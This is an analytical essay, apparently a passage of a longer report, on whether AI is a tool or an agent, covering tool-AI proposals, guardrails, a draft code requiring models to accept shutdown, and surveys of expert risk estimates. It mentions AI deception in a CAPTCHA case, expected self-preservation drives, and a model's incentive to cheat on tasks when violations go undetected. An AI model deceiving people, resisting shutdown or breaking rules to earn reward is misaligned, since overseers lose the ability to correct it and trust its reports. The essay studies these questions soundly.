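Parts of the El País reply are overstated. People write the program that trains a language model, but the training itself produces the model's billions of numbers, and developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. The CAPTCHA case is evidence of deception, at least as outward behaviour. And if software agents are forty years old, then agents of some sort exist. The teachers are more convincing about desires, but Harari had told the same audience that there is "zero evidence" that AIs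 can feel anything, so they were partly arguing against a claim he didn't make.

### Acting alone and answering for it

Much of the quarrel comes from different meanings of the word "agent". An agent in the engineering sense needs no consciousness or desire. A chess program can play a move that nobody foresaw without wanting to win. Margaryan can therefore be right that no machine is an agent in her sense, even if Harari is also right that some machines act without a person deciding each step. If an agent sends someone's savings to the wrong account, whether it can reflect on itself makes little difference to the victim. Margaryan's definition matters more for blame, because there is no point in blaming something that can't answer for what it did.

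So people can still be responsible for what an AI does, even if it is an agent. The owner of a pit bull is responsible when it bites, and a taxi company should be responsible for its driverless cars. In Harari's legend, the Anglo-Saxons decided for themselves to rebel, but Vortigern was still at fault for hiring them.

Harari also said of AI systems, "If they can think, they are agents," but that doesn't follow. A chess program in analysis mode works out an excellent move and displays it, and the person can still play something else. Whether a capable system acts on its conclusions depends partly on what its builders connect it to. For more than a decade, people have argued about whether builders could use this fact to keep even very powerful AI a tool.

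### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known proposal in 2012, when he helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Donors had asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (now Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to design an AGI with goals that its makers could prove harmless. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on such a system, even after a hundred experts had checked the proof. He thought people couldn't get such a complicated plan right without trying it out first.

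He suggested building tools instead. Google Maps gives each possible route a score and displays the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. They differ in what comes next:

- a tool shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives;
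- an agent carries the action out.

A tool version of the train-booking agent would list Friday's trains to Vienna without booking one. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a system, because its instructions are to report a calculation, not to bring about a result. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, so he thought we should picture AGI as a tool by default.

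Yudkowsky had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software finds answers without any overall aim, and that a tool short of data could display a request for more and leave the decision to a person. Later that year Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he preferred the name "planning Oracles". The name emphasizes the plans, which are probably the weakest part of the scheme. Suppose a hospital asks a very capable tool for the best plan to shorten its waiting lists. The hospital's most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge of appointments. *Tools want to become agents* makes this argument in general form. In the hospital example, the tool would have done exactly what Karnofsky wanted, and a busy manager might well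 accept the plan.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Karnofsky knew that some developers might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He said this called for security measures against unsafe launches, since anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory too. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen sees a more ordinary pressure to build agents, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (online by 2017) that they will beat tools in most competitive settings because they are both more useful and more intelligent.

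The argument about usefulness starts from the idea that people would rather have a task done for them than get advice on how to do it, as when a driver would prefer being driven to getting good directions. But people don't want this for every task, as the Quinnipiac answers on medical scans showed.

Next comes speed. Suppose an AI system drafts an answer to an insurance claim in five minutes and a clerk takes another five to check it. If the drafting becomes ten times faster, the job shrinks from 10 minutes to 5.5. If the drafting takes no time at all, the job still takes 5. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers:

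speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the human's share of the original time and s is how many times faster the AI becomes. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/h but can't pass it. If the human's share is one half, the firm can't more than double its speed while the clerk stays, and each improvement in the AI makes the clerk's work a larger share of the total time.

The clerk might still be worth having if the checks caught enough errors. Gwern replies that human checks lose their value as the AI improves. The best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. But chess suits the argument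 unusually well, because everyone knows within hours who won. An error in a contract or a bridge design may take years to appear, which makes it hard to tell whether the human checker has become useless.

The last step in the argument is that firms and armies that drop the human check will overtake those that keep it. That holds only if the errors that get through don't do them too much harm. Knight Capital, an American trading firm that Gwern mentions, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its trading software went wrong. Gwern takes this as a sign that no profitable firm in that business can keep many humans in the loop. But the loss nearly destroyed Knight, so it is also a reason for other firms to keep some humans there. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to continue.

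By 2026, AI was moving in the direction the forecast had predicted. In a November announcement, Microsoft (2026) described businesses connecting AI models to their data, passwords and infrastructure, so that agents can act "without human approval at every step". The company sells security products for these agents and gave no figures for how many businesses do this, so the statement is weak evidence about scale. The statement also leaves room for a person to approve important steps, such as payments. People still use AI as a tool, more or less as Karnofsky imagined, when they read a chatbot's answer and then decide what to do about it.

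Gwern's less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a mixture ignites, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within one degree. If the test temperatures are picked in advance, this takes about a hundred tests. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 50, discard the half of the range that the result rules out, and repeat. It needs only seven tests, because 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 100. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of size ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern calls this a toy problem, and gains in real ones are often smaller, but the same freedom helps a system decide which parts of an image to examine or how long to work on a question. An agent can also always choose to only report, so in principle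 it can match any tool.

Language models complicate this because they get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text that they did not select, which suggests that a tool can become very capable without acting. But people pursuing goals wrote that text, and a model that predicts it well also learns to imitate them. Gwern says that the danger of planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, proved able to imitate an agent convincingly. That ability may be why developers needed to add only an ordinary program around a language model to turn it into an agent.

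### Narrow services and Scientist AI

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disagreed with Gwern about the economics. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited job. A company looking for a new medicine might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are poisonous and a third to plan the trials, while people stayed in charge of the project. Drexler still took concerns about agents seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later statement that the importance of these concerns is "assumed, not debated". But somebody has to pass the work from one service to the next, and if the company gives that job to software too, the result is an agent made of narrow parts.

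In 2025, Yoshua Bengio returned to the idea of AI without goals when he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI". One part of the system would produce theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Besides helping researchers, the system could act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

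The guardrail is meant for a world in which people build agents, so it avoids the economic half of Gwern's objection. The other half still applies, because if agents become more intelligent than systems that only predict, the guardrail may fail to interpret the plans it checks. The limit on risk would also have to be very strict. Suppose it allows any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 10,000 actions at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%.

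### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has adopted some of the same thinking. In November 2025 its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, described in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* advanced systems that would "tend towards the domain specific" and lack "high degrees of autonomy", which sound much like Drexler's services. On 14 September 2026 the company published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, Suleyman presented it as a constitution of sorts and said a July attack by OpenAI agents on another company had made the matter urgent.

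The code would require a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and would forbid it to create its own goals or go beyond its authorised task. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it must fail the task. Digital Trends explains that the code's absolute limits take priority over an operator's policies, which take priority over the user's preferences. Microsoft also accepts a trade-off that Gwern would recognise, since it wants safe systems "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability", according to the draft quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*. It answers no to Harari's closing question, since it rejects legal personhood for AI and states that its models are not conscious. Anthropic, by contrast, says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude could have moral status.

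None of this would make Microsoft's models tools in Karnofsky's sense. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises one of the company's coding models as "agentic". Under the code, a model could choose many of its own steps, while people would choose its goals and could stop it at any time.

Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft. It opened a six-week public consultation and planned a revised version for around the end of 2026, to guide the models it develops from 2027. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company asked the public, among other things, where the wording was too loose to evaluate. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and admits that written aims alone can't ensure alignment, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence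 Looms*.

The rule about failing a task shows why. Reuters reports that the code treats any violation as a failure. Suppose trainers give a model 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for failing it or being caught breaking a rule. A model that can't finish honestly then loses nothing by cheating, and gains a point whenever the trainers miss it. To remove that incentive, the trainers must deduct points when they catch a violation. If they catch a fraction q of violations, the deduction has to be larger than (1 − q)/q points, which is 1 point if they catch half and 9 points if they catch a tenth. The rule therefore depends heavily on how well Microsoft can detect violations.

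The code also covers only the models that Microsoft builds itself. A customer who thinks they give up on tasks too easily can buy another company's agent.

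## A survey that found two camps among AI experts

Harari and his critics disagree about whether AI is still a tool. Severin Field, a physics graduate who had worked as an AI engineer at Intel, asked 111 AI experts a similar question and published their answers in February 2025. He concluded that they held two distinct worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. He also suggested that many sceptics about AI risk may not know the arguments for worrying. Growiec and Prettner present both claims as findings, and attach a low p(doom) to the first camp and a high one to the second. The survey is fair evidence that experts are divided, but much weaker evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains the scepticism.

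### Who answered

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. The exact rate is uncertain because some participants heard of the survey in other ways. Participants needed either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or a year in a relevant job, which is a low standard for an expert. Most were academics, who had a median of about five years' experience.

Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people. Field ran the project during a summer fellowship at ERA, a research programme in Cambridge, England, and most of these researchers came from the same fellowship. ERA looks for people "motivated to contribute to AI safety", so they were probably worried about AI before they applied. The fellowship ran from 1 July to 23 August 2024, and the survey answers probably date from the second half of 2024, before the AI agents of 2026.

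Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field also asked when they thought people should build AGI, with options from "as fast as possible" to "never", and how well they knew various terms from AI safety and machine learning. Participants then read a short text and rated statements again.

### Two clusters of beliefs

Field looked at which answers went together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If people who rate one statement highly also tend to rate another highly, r is positive. If they tend to rate the other one low, r is negative, and if the two ratings are unrelated, r is about 0. Field sorted five of the statements into two groups:

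| Statement | Cluster | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Controllable tool | 37% |
| We can always turn our AIs off if they behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Controllable tool | 43% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | Uncontrollable agent | 51% |
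| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% |

It makes sense that these beliefs go together, because a system with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off, and a catastrophe is easier to prevent if people can always switch the system off. One of the strongest correlations in the survey was between how seriously respondents took the danger and when they thought AGI should be built.

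But answers can be correlated without people forming two camps. Suppose one expert rates every tool statement 1, another rates every one 2, and so on up to 5. Any two tool statements are then perfectly correlated, though the experts are spread evenly across the scale. The percentages in the table show that many of Field's experts were in the middle. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. Those views are compatible, just as an aircraft engineer may think that passengers worry too much about crashes and still want colleagues to work on preventing them.

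The averages for different professions are also fairly close. On whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals, safety researchers averaged 2.57 and people in industry 3.50, which are on opposite sides of the neutral answer, 3, but less than one step apart. The safety researchers' average may come from even fewer than ten people, because seven whole-number ratings can average 2.57 and ten can't.

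The experts had much in common on two other questions. Only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. A majority, 57%, agreed that some AIs might deserve moral concern for their own welfare, and the experts' answers to that question had little to do with which cluster they leaned towards.

Other researchers have used latent profile analysis, which groups people rather than beliefs. It sorts people by their whole pattern of answers and compares how well different numbers of groups fit. Luye Bao and colleagues applied it to 2,352 AI scientists' views of AI's risks and benefits for society and found five groups, according to a summary by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The largest group, with 40.9% of the scientists, was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive and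 9.5% were sceptical. These answers may be older than Field's, since Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covered similar topics before ChatGPT came out. Bao and colleagues also didn't ask whether AI was a tool or an agent, so their five groups don't rule out Field's two. But they do suggest that dividing experts into worried and unworried leaves out many who are both hopeful and worried.

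Field's tool cluster also combines a belief about what AI is with a belief about how dangerous it is, even though a tool can be dangerous. One of his participants wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI destroying humanity.

This kind of worry is common in the field. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and asked what worried them most about AI. Nearly a quarter of the written answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only 3% mentioned existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. These results are consistent with Field's 77%, because a researcher may think colleagues should be concerned about a catastrophe and still worry more about fake news.

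### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field found that many AI experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Although 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, only 23% knew "scalable oversight" that well, 21% knew instrumental convergence, and 8% knew "coherent extrapolated volition". Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are becoming more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

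The 21% figure for instrumental convergence is probably the share of experts who knew the idea well or fairly well, as with the other terms. In his summary, Field describes it as the share who had *heard of* the idea, but he reports elsewhere that 63% were unfamiliar with it, which leaves 37% who knew at least something about it.

Experts who knew AI safety terms were less likely to agree with statements that treat AI as a tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field inferred from patterns like these that scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with it.

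The correlations are too weak to give this explanation much support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was r = −0.23. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one answer that is associated with variation in the other, about 5%.

The percentages are also based on small numbers of people. About 23 participants knew instrumental convergence well, so the gap between 29% and 41% amounts to about three people. The gap over switching AI off is larger, at 26 points, but the safety researchers may account for much of it. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and 15% of them, or four people, thought switching AI off would work. If all ten safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them thought so, the share among the other 16 would be 25%. The gap with everyone else would then shrink to 16 points, which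 is again about three people.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether worry about AI or familiarity with the safety literature came first. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the danger is remote. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* similarly argued that people who expect AGI only in the distant future are less likely to go into AI safety. That expectation could thus make someone both unworried and unfamiliar with the literature. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

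People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. "Instrumental convergence" is the usual name for the argument that predicts self-preservation drives in advanced AI. Only 21% of Field's participants knew the term well, but 51% expected such drives to emerge, so at least 30% expected them without knowing the term well.

The same reasoning could be used against people who worry about AI. Field found that concerned participants knew slightly less about empirical machine learning than the others, including difficult topics such as Markov random fields, which model how uncertain quantities depend on one another. A sceptic who inferred from this that people fear AI because they don't know how it works would be making an inference as weak as Field's, for the same reasons.

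### What happens when experts hear the arguments

If sceptics mainly lack information, giving them some should change their minds. Field tested this by having each participant spend less than five minutes reading one of four texts, one of which was a control. Another was an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and a third was a dramatic account of AI's dangers by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Participants generally found the readings plausible and liked Russell's best. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

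This result counts somewhat against the unfamiliarity explanation, though the test was weak. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly divided, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes is also very little time to give up a view formed over a career. Some participants objected to the reasoning. One complained that the text relied on naive extrapolation from a graph, noting that by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows.

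Longer conversations seem to do more. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Field later used these interviews to choose the objections for his survey. Gates explained the alignment problem and the argument that a capable system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, then asked whether each was valid. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Analyzing the results in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes people who had already heard of AI safety as "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic to the arguments. This matches the correlation Field found, which was also weak.

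But Gates' interviews also show that many experts reject the arguments after hearing them. Of the 91 who responded to the argument about switching off, 36 never accepted it during the conversation. Their most common reasons were that developers wouldn't give a system goals that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. These are disagreements about how developers will build AI, and defining terms wouldn't settle them. Gates writes that believing AGI will happen at all was "approximately a prerequisite" for concern, so some of the disagreement about danger may be about whether AGI is coming.

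Familiarity may matter even less outside the profession. Kestin and Soares (2026) found no significant link between prior knowledge of the topic and risk estimates among people arriving at a Harvard book talk (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

### Company labs and universities

Nobody seems to have repeated Field's survey. The closest follow-up is his own *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 people who agreed, out of 182 invited. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research and might therefore build their own successors. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

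The main division was between universities and the companies that build the most advanced models. Most company researchers saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of telling a groundbreaking idea from a mediocre one.

Some of the explanations support Field's earlier view. Company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work, while a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about them at all. Other explanations have little to do with information. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, and another student said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at the companies, and several sceptics pointed out that those companies need to impress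 investors.

The interviews also complicate the earlier finding that people in industry leaned towards the tool view. "Industry" can include a bank engineer who uses machine learning to detect card fraud, and whose experience of AI may be quite unlike that of someone training the newest models at OpenAI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. An average for industry as a whole may hide the views of the people who build the most advanced systems.

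The participants in Field and colleagues' interviews largely agreed that AI would develop gradually from "assistants" or "tools" into "autonomous AI developers", a view that cuts across the two camps. They disagreed mostly about what would come after that. On this view, it can be right to call AI a tool in one year and an agent in a later one. Field's original statements referred to "future AIs" and "sufficiently advanced" ones without giving a date, so two experts with the same expectations could have rated the statements differently because one was thinking of 2030 and the other of 2100.

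## One question put to researchers, a Harvard audience and language models

Field's survey used ratings from 1 to 5, which don't show how probable people think a disaster is. Three other studies used a question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put it to AI researchers in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Kestin and Soares put an altered version to the audience of their Harvard book talk in March 2026. Kauk gave the original wording to 241 language models (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

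| Study | Respondents | Form of the answer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Any percentage | 5% | 16.2% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people, before the talk | One of seven ranges | In the range 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Kauk | 241 language models | Any probability, averaged over five runs | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The question covers both extinction and disempowerment, which avoids the misunderstanding between Alice and Bob, who each had a different outcome in mind. But nobody can tell how much of an answer is for extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of researchers, writes that there is some evidence that this share is low, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their free-text answers. The January 2024 headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the result.

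### What the researchers answered

Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Each received $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. To keep it short, the team showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents. Each person who reached the extinction question saw one of three versions. Everyone also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that such machines will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

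| What respondents rated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median answer was 5%, but researchers' answers varied widely. Kauk reexamined the 1,321 answers to the first version and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty answered 0% and about as many answered 70% or more. The high answers pull the mean up to three times the median.

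The researchers also do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. On the question with five outcomes, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

### How the wording changed the answers

Losing control of AI is one way AI could ruin humanity, so ruin from that cause can't be more probable than ruin by AI in general. But the researchers who read the version about control gave higher answers than those who read the general version, with a median of 10% instead of 5%. Researchers were assigned a version at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. The gap between the means is 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had a gap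 in the same direction. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have long known that people sometimes rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

The hundred-year limit made less difference. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, and left the median at 5%. Apparently most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century.

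The item with five outcomes produced the lowest mean, 9%, although it should have produced the highest figures because it is conditional on someone building the machines. Respondents had only 100 points to share among the outcomes, so those who gave points to the first four may have had few left for the last. Some also possibly counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". The survey results can't separate these explanations, but the same pool of people, in the same quarter of an hour, gave a mean of 9% or 19% depending on the question.

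Wording had an even larger effect on answers about timing. On average, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap, and they accept that such effects count against treating any single answer as an accurate forecast.

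People who aren't used to very small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that the many answers of 10% and 50% can't all come from people trying to express a tiny probability. This seems right for most of the researchers, who work with probabilities for a living, though nobody has tried showing them the examples of rare events.

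### Earlier and later rounds

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in each of the first three surveys, while the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68% and then to 70%.

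Between 2022 and 2023, researchers became less worried by one measure but not by another. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered the second question in 2022, so that year's figure is rough. In the same period, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Somewhat surprisingly, expecting such machines 13 years sooner had no visible effect on how dangerous researchers thought AI was.

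The 5% figure also does not hold in every survey. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

The results of the 2024 round have still not appeared. Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", and a year later Kauk was still using the answers from 2023. The best-known figures on what AI researchers believe are three years old and predate nearly all the AI agents that people now argue about.

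### Objections to the survey

Several researchers complained about the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, partly because of its funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has come to treat AI as a threat to human survival. Grace answers that such work is easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents, to persuade people of all opinions to take part. The questions and anonymised answers are public, so others can check the results, but this doesn't rule out a funder influencing which questions the survey includes.

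Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required him to assume high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. The second objection applies to the item with five outcomes but not to the general extinction question, which doesn't make that assumption and still produced a higher mean.

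Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He called the questions "baseless speculation" because they gave no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. The control version does mention a mechanism, though a vague one, and the answers were higher. This supports van Erven more than Grace, because people who had already worked out the risk carefully shouldn't change their answer when the question names one of its causes. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and 16 minutes for the whole survey leaves no time for one.

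Grace largely concedes this. She regards the numbers as rough guesses, but thinks they matter because people had often assumed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey shows that it is false, and a median of 3% would show this about as well as 5%.

The remaining objection is that worried people may be more likely to reply. To limit this, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

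The team also looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Women, people in industry and people with at least a thousand citations each replied at between 60% and 70% of the expected rate. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had correctly guessed that the survey would attract junior people with less email. This skew does not seem to have changed the result, however. Among respondents with more than a thousand citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

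Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among those who had thought about these effects little or very little, and 9% among those who had thought about them a lot. One table in the paper shows a far wider gap, with 71% of those who had thought more about the subject putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. That contradicts another table, which gives a median of 5% for what seems to be the same group on the same item.

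Other answers suggest that the sample was not full of alarmists. More respondents said faster AI progress would make them optimistic (38%) than said the same of slower progress (35%). A majority (55%) thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

These checks make a large bias unlikely, but a small one would be enough to move the median. With a 15% response rate, the opinions of the whole group depend mostly on people who didn't answer. Suppose that 58% of respondents give an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, and that a share x of the others would have done so. The share in the whole group is then

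0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × x

which falls below one half once x is less than about 49%. A difference of nine points between those who replied and those who didn't would therefore bring the median under 5%. It probably wouldn't bring it anywhere near zero.

Mitchell also criticized the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors may worry more about discrimination than about extinction. None of these checks can resolve that problem, because comparing people who replied with people who ignored the invitation doesn't show what people who were never invited think.

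### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares surveyed a very different group, a Harvard audience, on 11 March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match anonymous surveys from before and after the event for 89 of them.

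The mean estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, and it rose to 56.9% afterwards. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. By the end, the better informed tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), which had not been the case on arrival. The newcomers may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have been easier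 to persuade. The study had no control group, and without a later follow-up it can't show how long the change lasted. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour.

People who attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to take the idea seriously already. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in a 2024 survey. The audience's median of 50%, against 5% for AI researchers, therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that the audience is ten times as worried.

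The audience also answered a different question, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, and such a condition can change an estimate a lot. Christiano's estimate of an AI takeover more than tripled when he assumed that nobody tried to prevent it. The Harvard condition is milder, since companies could still make their own safety efforts, but it excludes government intervention.

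The answer format may have mattered too. The researchers in 2023 could type any number, while the Harvard audience picked from seven ranges, only two of which were below 20%. Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint. An audience member who thought the chance was 5%, the median among the researchers, would have been on the border between the two lowest ranges and counted as either 2.5% or 12.5%. The surveys were also two and a half years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time. Kestin and Soares acknowledge all these differences. Their design is better suited to measuring the change during the evening, because the same 89 people answered the same question twice.

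### The answers of 241 language models

Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, used the researchers' exact wording. On 6 November 2026 he sent it to general-purpose models from 33 developers through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model had to return a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The models had no web access, so this didn't test how they forecast when they can do research. Kauk repeated every request five times and averaged the answers. The test cost about $35, less than the payment to one of Grace's respondents.

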